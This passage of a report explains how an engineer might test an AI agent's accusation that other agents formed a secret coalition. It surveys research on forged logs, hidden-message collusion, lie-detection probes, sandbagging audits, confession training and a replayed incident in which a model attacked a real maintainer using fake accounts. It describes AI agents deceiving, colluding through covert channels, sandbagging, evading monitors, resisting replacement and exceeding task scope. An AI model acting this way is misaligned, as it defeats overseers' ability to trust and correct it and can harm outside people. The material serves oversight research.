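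Recruited agents may still be dangerous, since they agreed to join, but the company would be wrong to treat the agent that recruited them as a rescued insider. The order of events is the best guide to who started the coalition, so the engineer needs the earliest notes and invitations, with reliable evidence of who wrote them. If the accuser wrote the first of these, she should treat the accuser as a suspect too.

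### Forged logs and records the accuser could not alter

A language model can easily forge logs, so the engineer should give little weight to how authentic a record looks and much more to who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined this problem in the software that runs an agent by passing messages to the model, calling its tools and recording what happened. They audited 16 such frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. Some records also had innocent gaps. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out tool calls the model had made.

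A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so later edits can be detected. Dai and colleagues gave a program such a chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them.

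Asking models to check for alterations was not reliable either. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked models whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. At Claude's rates, if it found nothing wrong with the accuser's logs, the odds that someone had altered them would fall only by about half.

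The successful check used a second record, in which a separate system logged everything that passed between the software and the model, along with the programs run and files changed. The researchers compared the two records in both directions and found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. They had set the comparison rules before those runs. They then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. It succeeded 35 times, always by reusing a genuine sentence from the record, until the researchers changed the rules.

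The model's supplier had also stored all 708 calls from those runs, and its copies matched the second record exactly. The engineer could ask her own supplier whether it keeps such copies. They would show what each agent wrote and when, but not whether it was true.

An outside record still has to be out of reach of anyone who might want to change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that stores a hash chain off the machine running the agent. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the entire chain, and the operator could detect this only by having stored the chain's latest hash elsewhere.

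The records must also identify the right agent. In Zhao's example, a mail server logs an email that is missing from the agent's own log, but a person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent it. If the payments company's agents share an account, even a perfect log would not show which of them wrote the notes. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the record ties each action to a particular agent, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Nobody, including the operator, could then deny or change any of these without detection.

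Standards for agent logs are still early. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a draft on identity for AI agents. Zhao notes that the minimum log required by the draft includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of a message. A log that met only this minimum might show that the review agent edited the configuration file but not what it wrote there.

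### Detecting hidden messages without a key

The accuser may not have a key, or the engineer may not trust the one it provides. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking content. A well-hidden message cannot be found by reading the text, but its recipient's behavior may still reveal it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing how the same text affects agents that can decode it and agents that cannot.

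Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turned a similar idea into a test. In a simulated market, one seller used a feature of its messages' wording, unrelated to their meaning, to tell a partner whether to keep or lower its price. Denamganaï reworded the messages without changing their meaning and measured how much this altered the partner's decisions. He then repeated the measurement with an uninvolved copy of the same model in the partner's place, without the private instructions or notes.

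When the sellers used a code, rewording their messages affected the partner by 0.59 more than the outsider, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a code, the gap was close to zero, even when the sellers colluded through a shared reward or one of them openly stated its plans. Models that only read the messages did much worse. One that read a single seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages flagged collusion in 9 of the 10 markets that had none.

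The engineer could use this test to check for planted evidence by removing the blank spaces from the configuration file and seeing whether the test agent behaves differently. If the bug-fixer planted the notes and the test agent knew nothing about them, removing them should make no difference. If the test agent reacts and an outsider does not, the test agent is using a private channel, though the channel may be harmless or the accuser may have taught it the code.

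A negative result would be weaker evidence. The test misses codes that depend on what a message is about rather than how it is worded. It could also miss a convention that every copy of a model already shares, because the outsider would understand it too. Denamganaï used a scripted speaker and agents that did not try to evade the test.

Another approach is to use a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly signalled to one another. The best method for each of four models scored at least 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the detector ranked every colluding group above every honest one. Models reading the transcripts could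 not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples, and even with examples Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

The probes transferred only partly to settings where nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so text monitors would have had little evidence to find either. The engineer would also need access to the models' internal activity, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

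Mohsin and Rahman found a more serious problem when they gave some agents the same instruction to collude but had them refuse. The published probe could not tell these agents from real colluders, scoring 0.46. Their version of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe they also trained on refusers scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input. The probe had mostly been detecting that someone had asked the agent to collude. An accuser could therefore invite the review agent into a plot, be refused, and then report it to an engineer whose detector would flag it anyway.

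Even a good detector covers only the channels it is set to monitor. Rose and colleagues cite a recent security incident in which agents confined to closed test environments exploited a software flaw to create unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on outsiders. The file the bug-fixer names may be only one of several channels.

### When a true report looks false

The accuser's predictions can also fail because the accused have learned of a true report and stopped, which could also make an honest accuser lose its deposit. The more likely such a leak is, the less a failed prediction counts against the report. Suppose a prediction would come true 80% of the time if the bloc is real and unaware of the investigation, and 5% of the time if there is no bloc. A failed prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts the engineer's odds that the bloc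 is real by almost four-fifths. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a real bloc has found out and stopped, and that the prediction would then come true only 5% of the time. The ratio rises to about 0.61, and the same failure cuts her odds by only about two-fifths.

She should estimate the chance of a leak before she knows the results. If she raises the estimate only after a prediction fails, she will protect the accusation from any evidence against it, as the Iraq analysts did when inspectors found no laboratories. She should base the estimate on things she can check, such as whether any of the accused opened a document that mentioned the report.

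A coalition that stops communicating still cannot change backups it cannot access. If those backups show notes in the configuration file every working day until the investigator questioned the agents, and none afterwards, the sudden stop is evidence that whoever wrote the notes knew about the investigation. The accuser knew about it too, so the investigator still has to find out which agent wrote them.

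## Testing whether the accuser is telling the truth

The records may not show who wrote the notes, for example if all the agents share one account. The engineer then has to decide how much to believe the bug-fixing agent. Researchers have developed several ways to detect when a model is lying, but the agent can also be wrong without lying.

### How readily models accuse falsely

In a game with hidden roles, researchers know who is guilty, so they can count false accusations. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, had language models play 192 games of a version of Among Us. Two of the eight players were impostors who secretly killed the others, known as crewmates. The crewmates won if they finished their tasks or voted out both impostors. Before each vote, the players held a meeting in which each could speak up to three times.

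The impostors made 1,610 counter-accusations, more than eight per game, and gave 369 false eyewitness reports. In 45 cases they invented a whole group of witnesses. A language model counted these claims, and it agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The crewmates won only seven games by voting out both impostors.

The impostors also turned on their own partners 92 times. An accuser may do this to look innocent, as the bug-fixer would if it exposed three real partners to protect a fourth. But the game's rules gave impostors a reason to lie, so these figures show what models can do rather than how often they would do it at work.

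Honest accusers can also look deceptive. *WOLF* (2025) describes 100 games of Werewolf, in which werewolves hide among villagers. One player, the Seer, can secretly learn who the werewolves are but cannot prove it, much like a truthful defector. On average, 61.8% of the other players flagged a Seer's statement as deceptive, compared with 60.1% for a werewolf's and 49.8% for an ordinary villager's. A flag was therefore almost useless for telling a werewolf from a Seer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. The Seers drew some of this suspicion by hedging and leaving things out, and a defector that is afraid of its former partners might do the same.

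### Reports that nobody asked for

Models sometimes report wrongdoing without being told to. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open source tool for automated AI model safety* describes a study in which AI agents tested 14 models in 111 scenarios. In one part, the models worked inside fictional organisations and came across apparent misconduct. Whether they reported it depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit.

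Some models reported explicitly harmless conduct, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. According to The Decoder, the researchers suggested that models often respond to the cues of a familiar story instead of weighing the harm. Oddly formatted notes passed between agents about to lose their jobs could be such a cue.

Models also stay silent about serious matters. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had to improve an email to investors and found a legal file showing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused the task and sometimes just improved the email. So the engineer should not conclude much from the other agents' silence about the bloc.

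### Honest mistakes and invented explanations

A model is lying if it says something it believes is false, and inaccurate if its belief is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A lie detector can test only honesty, so it would clear an accuser that had mistaken similarities between three agents for an agreement among them.

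Models make sincere errors even about themselves. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals, had learned to conceal things or gamed its evaluations. It had no such training, yet it confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the set. Llama 3.3 70B is fairly weak by current standards, but if the engineer asked the bug-fixer whether it had belonged to a secret group, a "yes" might also reflect only a tendency to say yes.

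A model can also invent its reasons without meaning to deceive. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used examples to teach models that a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice. If so, the bug-fixer's reasons for joining and leaving the bloc could be invented even if it did join and leave.

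Some researchers are looking for internal signs of a genuine self-report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models trained to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. With enough of this training, some could describe the preferences accurately without being taught to. In these models, the internal processes behind the decisions and the descriptions were more alike than in models that described their preferences wrongly. This may eventually help to test what an accuser says about its own motives, but it does not apply to what the accuser says about other agents.

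For now, the engineer can check for error by replaying the accuser's situation with one thing changed. Suppose she restores 100 copies of the bug-fixer as it was just before the accusation and gives them a configuration file she knows is innocent. If 30 copies report a bloc anyway, and 80 do when she plants a real exchange of notes instead, an accusation from this agent has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7. If only two report a bloc when given the innocent file, the ratio is 40.

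She can test for a grudge in the same way, by removing every record that the review agent rejected the bug-fixer's work. If most copies then stop accusing the review agent, a grudge probably motivated the accusation. But the accusation could still be true, and copies that recognise a test may behave differently.

### Probes and other lie detectors

Researchers train probes on a model's internal activity to catch deliberate lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in *Telling FIBS*, half of which contained a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. They trained probes on these conversations, then tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the text. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged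 3% of the honest denials.

The engineer might need the model's supplier to run such a probe. She would also have to word her questions carefully, because these probes detect false statements but not misleading true ones. If the bug-fixer truthfully says only that the three agents pass notes, the probe should find nothing wrong, even if the bug-fixer is protecting the agent that manages passwords. She should ask whether any other agent is involved and insist on a yes or no answer.

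The role the model is playing when she questions it can matter just as much. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of the denials when a free-tier user asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that in the free-tier role the model may in some sense believe it has no such goal. She should therefore question the bug-fixer under the same instructions and in the same role it had when it made the accusation, not as a general-purpose assistant.

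Asking a model whether it lied can work well. Anthropic compared methods of this kind in November 2025 on models it had made dishonest. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, models asked separately to classify their own statements scored 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. General honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

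Hopkins and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple questions, while small models were close to chance. The engineer could give a fresh copy a transcript of the bug-fixer's statement and ask whether "the AI" had lied. But the copy would have only the transcript, so it might detect a contradiction but could not determine what the bug-fixer had seen.

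### What a detector adds to an accusation

Suppose that before using the probe, the engineer puts the chance that the accusation is true at 20%, that it is a lie at 40%, and that it is an honest mistake at 40%. As in the test of the two denials, the probe catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest statements. It does not flag the accusation.

An honest statement passes 97% of the time and a lie 6% of the time, so the pass favours honesty over lying by about 16 to 1. But a mistaken accuser passes as easily as a correct one. The new probabilities are in proportion to

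- true: 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194
- lie: 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024
- honest mistake: 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.388

When the accuser passes the lie detector, the chance of a lie falls from 40% to 4%, but the chance that the accusation is true rises only from 20% to 32%. An honest mistake is now the most likely explanation, at 64%. As evidence for the coalition, the pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and even a perfect detector could not raise it above 2.

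A flag would be much more informative, because it makes both kinds of honest accuser less likely. The table shows the result for the same starting probabilities and three levels of detector performance. The middle row uses invented rates for a mediocre detector, and the last row uses the rates for Bird Labs on the free tier.

| Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Chance accusation is true if it passes | Chance accusation is true if flagged |
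|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 32% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% | 13% |
| 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |

Running the same probe ten times on the same statement adds little evidence, because its errors will probably repeat. A flag also applies only to the statement the probe tested, so an agent that lies about when it left the bloc may still be telling the truth about who is in it.

### Why the measured rates may not carry over

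The engineer cannot assume that the top row of the table applies to her. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on models they told to lie or trained to lie, and the detectors perform differently on the two. Cooney and colleagues tested probes and other detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something. When they only told the original models to lie, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning scored between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65.

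A detector that did read the reasoning scored 0.82. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying, so the test favoured this detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes later did much better on several of this research group's models, which suggests that more training data and better designs help.

If the bug-fixer is lying, though, probably nobody told it or trained it to. Experiments on collusion suggest that choices a model makes for itself are harder to detect. Mohsin and Rahman let agents decide whether to join a plot and trained a probe on their decisions. With the invitation removed from the models' input, the probe scored 0.73 at distinguishing agents that joined from those that refused.

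The way researchers build these tests is also circular. To prove that a model is lying, they must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, the tests therefore include only lies that can be detected in some setting, which excludes any model that hides its beliefs in every setting.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that many of the standard examples of AI deception are strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a secret agent who denies a security breach may be writing fiction. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in that role with stage directions about its posture and its eyes. An instruction can also change what a model believes.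 When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere. A detector that catches reflexes and role-play may not catch an agent that is lying to get a rival shut down.

Detectors also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to detect half of the types of lie in their collection. The models' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half. The researchers note that an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, produced a similar result. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five simple probes it tested rated honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

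Mohsin and Rahman note that probes for lying can also fire on honest text that discusses deception. A truthful defector's account is mostly about deception, so a probe could wrongly flag it. Before relying on a probe, the engineer should collect statements she knows to be honest about plots and secret messages, ideally from the same agent, and measure how often the probe flags them. It will be harder to estimate how many lies the probe catches, because she would need real examples of the bug-fixer making false accusations.

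A detector can also lose its value if developers use it in training. Cundy's *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* reports that penalising detected lies produced honest models in some conditions and up to 80% deceptive responses in others. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that one of the conditions for success was a detector that caught a high share of lies. The company should keep at least one detector that it has never used to train its agents.

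### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to admit misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

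In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording indicates that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If the model broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. Most of the failures came from genuine confusion, so confession training is weakest against honest mistakes.

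Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why an honest confession might earn more reward than a dishonest one even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model does best by using the trick, and in its confession it could try to fool the judge again with the same 50% chance. But it is easy to show how the trick worked, so an honest confession will probably succeed more than half the time.

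This argument works well for an accuser that has invented its story, because if the bug-fixer forged the notes, it can explain how and the engineer can check. It works much less well for an accuser that insists it has nothing to admit. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts the argument for today's models but doubts that it will hold for long. Checking an AI's claim that all is well is as hard as checking the original work, and the bug-fixer's claim that the bloc has no other members has the same problem. An admission that the accusation was false would be strong evidence against it, but the lack of an admission would be only weak evidence that the accusation was true.

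The company's own terms could also discourage an accuser from confessing. Confession training depends on the model losing nothing by its admission, but an accuser that has lodged a reporting deposit would lose it by admitting to a lie. Returning the deposit to any accuser that withdraws a false report would solve this but make lying less risky, because an accuser could wait to see whether the engineer believed it and withdraw only if she seemed doubtful. As a compromise, the company could return half of the deposit, and only if the accuser withdraws the report before the engineer has revealed any doubts.

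Another form of this training, described in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), used just 770 examples to teach models to admit factual errors. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives nearly every time they were questioned. However, those objectives came from written instructions, and objectives acquired in training may be harder to draw out. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. The researchers applied it to a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal doing so. In answer to 100 general questions, the model revealed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours but never the aim behind them.

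*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter entirely in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change how the model behaves. The engineer could ask the supplier to attach such an adapter to a saved copy of the bug-fixer and leave the original untouched. She should still treat its reports as leads to check, since nobody has shown that such a reporter is accurate about what other agents did.

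### Questioning separate copies

Police question suspects separately because people who have invented a story tend to disagree about details they did not rehearse. The engineer can question as many separate copies of the bug-fixer as she likes. She can also rephrase each question, or ask about events in reverse order. Smith and colleagues think questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, if its answers stay the same when the wording changes. They add that this may fail if the model is sustaining a lie, because it will give the same false answer each time.

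Copies with the same training and notes are especially good at this, and they may even invent the same details. Suppose the engineer asks two copies which of 20 settings stood next to the first hidden note. If the event was real and the bug-fixer remembers it, the copies might agree 90% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 5% of the time, so a match would have a likelihood ratio of 18. But two copies inventing an answer might agree 60% of the time because they both pick the most obvious setting, which would lower the ratio to 1.5.

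She can measure this by giving fresh copies the configuration file without the bug-fixer's memory, telling them to invent a story about hidden notes, and counting how often their details match. The useful questions are those on which the invented answers rarely agree. Even on those questions, agreement among copies that have the memory shows only that they are drawing on the same information, which could be a false or forged memory.

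Contradictions are ambiguous too, because a model's answers vary somewhat by chance, and an honest agent with sparse notes may fill the gaps differently each time. One lie also doesn't prove that an agent is a liar in general. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on their own plausible but false reasoning, and this had nearly the same effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty on other subjects. If that holds for the bug-fixer, catching it in a lie about its bug reports would reveal little about its accusation, and a long record of honest bug reports wouldn't be very reassuring either.

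Direct questions are still worth asking, because an agent may admit to something only when asked. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on an AI research project, secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros and let the run appear to succeed. It disclosed this only when asked to attest directly to what it had done. The engineer should ask the bug-fixer whether it wrote any of the notes, whether it invited anyone to join and whether it has left anyone out of its account.

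### Putting accuser and accused before a judge

Another approach is to let the accuser and the accused argue before a judge. AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their judge. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. This is most plausible when both sides can see the same evidence and can show the judge the step that decides the question.

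The engineer's dispute is less suitable. The bug-fixer says it saw an agreement, the others say there was none, and neither side can show her what it saw. An innocent agent and a guilty one would both deny the charge. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, gave a model that knew it was misaligned a choice between confessing to the model evaluating it and deceiving that model. All four models tested chose deception every time, and three fooled the evaluator every time. The scenario gave them a reason to deceive, and the threat of shutdown might give the accused agents one too. Their denials therefore provide almost no evidence.

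Ahn and colleagues' games are an even closer match, since players accused one another and then voted. The two impostors answered accusations with their own, and the crewmates rarely voted both of them out. A model acting as judge might also shield the accused, like the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. If the bug-fixer secretly works with one of the accused, the two could stage a convincing quarrel while both avoid mentioning the agent that manages passwords.

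A confrontation can still help the engineer find evidence. She should hold it between saved copies on an isolated machine, so that the agents still at work do not learn what the bug-fixer has said. She could ask each side to name a record that would prove its account and that it could not have altered. If the copy of the test agent says the bug-fixer planted the notes, it might point to the supplier's stored calls for the day the first note appeared. She can then look up which agent wrote that note without relying on either agent's word.

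## Testing what the accused can do and what they intend

A record of who wrote each note would show what the agents did, but not whether the three accused agents are better at breaking into computer systems than their scores suggest, or whether they intend to make next month's changeover fail. To check those claims, the engineer has to test the accused agents. She should again use saved copies on an isolated machine and begin with ability, because a test can prove it outright.

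### Drawing out a hidden ability

A failed test proves much less, because the agent may be sandbagging or may have lacked the right tools. Researchers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*.

The engineer could start by comparing each accused agent with a fresh copy of the same model. The copy's memory file is empty, so it hasn't read any agreement the three made in their notes to get questions wrong. Suppose the review agent answers 40% of the security questions correctly and the fresh copy answers 75%. Something in the review agent's memory is then lowering its score, and she can remove entries one at a time to find out what. If both score 40%, either the model lacks the ability or its training has taught it to underperform. She can test a related model, such as one of similar size from the same developer, to get a rough idea of what score to expect.

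She can also vary the prompt, for example by rewording the questions, breaking a problem into steps or promising that a high score will have no bad consequences. Further training is a more powerful method. It adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to give answers like a few correct examples. One example cannot teach a model much about computer security, so a large jump in its score after training on one suggests it already had the knowledge.

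### Who won the sandbagging games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested these methods in a contest between two teams. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Each sandbagger did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the model still had the ability. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

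The red team won. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and accused all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is the same score as accusing every model and one fewer than accusing none.

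| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading answers and varying prompts | The red team defeated both by training sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model |
| Probes for deception | They picked up one sandbagger on many tests, but double negatives set off false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | This restored every sandbagger's full performance, but sometimes raised honest models' scores too |
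| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse | Neither removed the sandbagging or revealed it |

Training was thus much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Suppose that training on a single example produces a large jump in 95% of sandbaggers and 40% of honest models. These rates are invented, because ten models across a practice game and the final one are too few to estimate real ones. A jump would then multiply the odds of sandbagging by only about 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40), while the absence of a jump would divide them by 12 (0.60 / 0.05).

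The second figure assumes that training almost always exposes a model that is holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals. If training exposed only 60% of such models, finding no jump would cut the odds by only a third.

If one example takes the review agent from 40% to 75%, the payments company should still plan for an agent with the higher ability, whether or not it hid that ability on purpose. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers can cause hidden underperformance by accident. For example, a developer may try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it. A jump would therefore support the bug-fixing agent's claim about the review agent's skill much more than its claim about a conspiracy.

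### How the accuser narrows the search

The blue team had to search without an informant, but the engineer has the bug-fixer. She should ask it exactly which questions the accused agents miss and under what conditions. For example, it might say that the review agent fails questions about stolen passwords whenever the prompt includes the security test's standard heading.

Without this claim, she might have to try 20 topics with 10 styles of prompt, or 200 combinations. If each comparison gives a false alarm one time in 20, she should expect about 10 false alarms even if the agent is honest. If the bug-fixer names one combination in advance, she makes only one comparison, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The claim also helps her choose the subject of the training examples. In the games, training helped only when the examples came from a test on which the model was underperforming, so examples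 about the wrong subject could leave the sandbagging in place.

She should repeat the comparison with files that the bug-fixer could not have edited, in case its edits caused the effect. She should also test some subjects and agents that it didn't mention, including the agent that manages passwords.

### What it means for a model to intend something

The accusation about the changeover is harder to test because people disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. The engineer does not have to settle that question, because she can use two working definitions of intent, each of which leads to predictions.

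An agent can intend an outcome in a behavioural sense or an internal one. In the behavioural sense, it intends an outcome if it takes different steps in different situations that all lead to the outcome, and stops taking them when they would no longer help. In the internal sense, it intends an outcome if its internal activity represents that outcome as something to bring about, and altering the representation changes what the agent does. The company can test behaviour with saved copies of the agent, but it would need the supplier's help to examine internal activity.

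For example, the engineer could stage 50 changeovers in which a new model will replace the review agent and 50 in which it will replace an unrelated program. She would vary how the agent could spoil the changeover, sometimes by editing a settings file and sometimes by approving a faulty change. A careless agent should make about the same number of mistakes in both sets. If the review agent does something that would spoil the changeover in 18 runs of the first set and 2 of the second, carelessness is a poor explanation.

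This would still not show that the agent belongs to a bloc, since models have resisted shutdown and protected one another in tests without any agreement to do so. She could repeat the first set after deleting the notes that the bug-fixer says contain the plan. If the harmful runs fall from 18 to 3, the notes are causing the behaviour. If they stay at about 18, the agent may resist replacement, but the notes are not the reason.

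### Audits for hidden goals

A *hidden-goal audit* is an investigation meant to find an aim that a model was trained to have and conceal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, and to hide that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

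The engineer is in much the same position as the fourth team, because the company rents its models. She has an advantage over all four teams, since the bug-fixer has told her which aim to look for. But she also needs to know how often an audit finds a hidden aim in an innocent model, and she can't learn that from a success rate of three in four on a guilty one. If audits flag 10% of innocent models, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.10, or 7.5. If they flag 60%, the ratio is 1.25. The sandbagging games, inspired by the earlier audit, added honest models that the red team had designed to look suspicious. The blue team accused all of them in the first phase.

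Later tools have made the training data less necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a piece of activity in words, and a second learns to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. A description scores higher in training the closer the reconstruction is to the original. On a test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, AI agents with this tool did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data.

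The training does not directly reward descriptions for accuracy or readability, so a fluent description might still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. If the supplier reported that the review agent's activity translated as "prevent the replacement", the engineer should ask whether suppressing that activity stopped the agent from interfering.

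Jordan Taylor, the lead researcher on the sandbagging games, thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model's designers put it there and the model is aware of it. Goals or habits that a model cannot report are usually much harder to find, especially if they appear only under particular conditions. An agreement in a memory file should be among the easier cases, because the agent has to read it to act on it. A disposition that the three agents acquired in training, and that only a changeover triggers, would be among the harder ones.

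### Replaying an incident

The engineer can also learn about an agent's intentions by returning it to a moment when it acted and changing what it knew. The UK institute did this after an incident in July 2026 involving Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it targeted "personas".

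If the model attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, learning that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its commands. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

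With about four of the added facts, on average, the model became more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The researchers added randomly chosen combinations of facts, so the study does not measure each fact's effect. In her own replays of the changeover, the engineer should change one thing at a time where she can, such as whether the agent will be replaced or whether the notes are in its memory. Otherwise she may see the behaviour change without learning why.

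Other models besides Mythos 5 also gave answers that conflicted with their actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers suggest that training may have shaped the models' answers to direct questions more successfully than their conduct during long, difficult tasks.

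The accused agents' denials were already weak evidence, and the replay shows that even a sincere answer may be a poor guide to what an agent will do. If the review agent says that sabotaging a changeover would be wrong, its answer shows that it can recognise sabotage when asked, but it might still sabotage one.

### Reasoning that excuses the act

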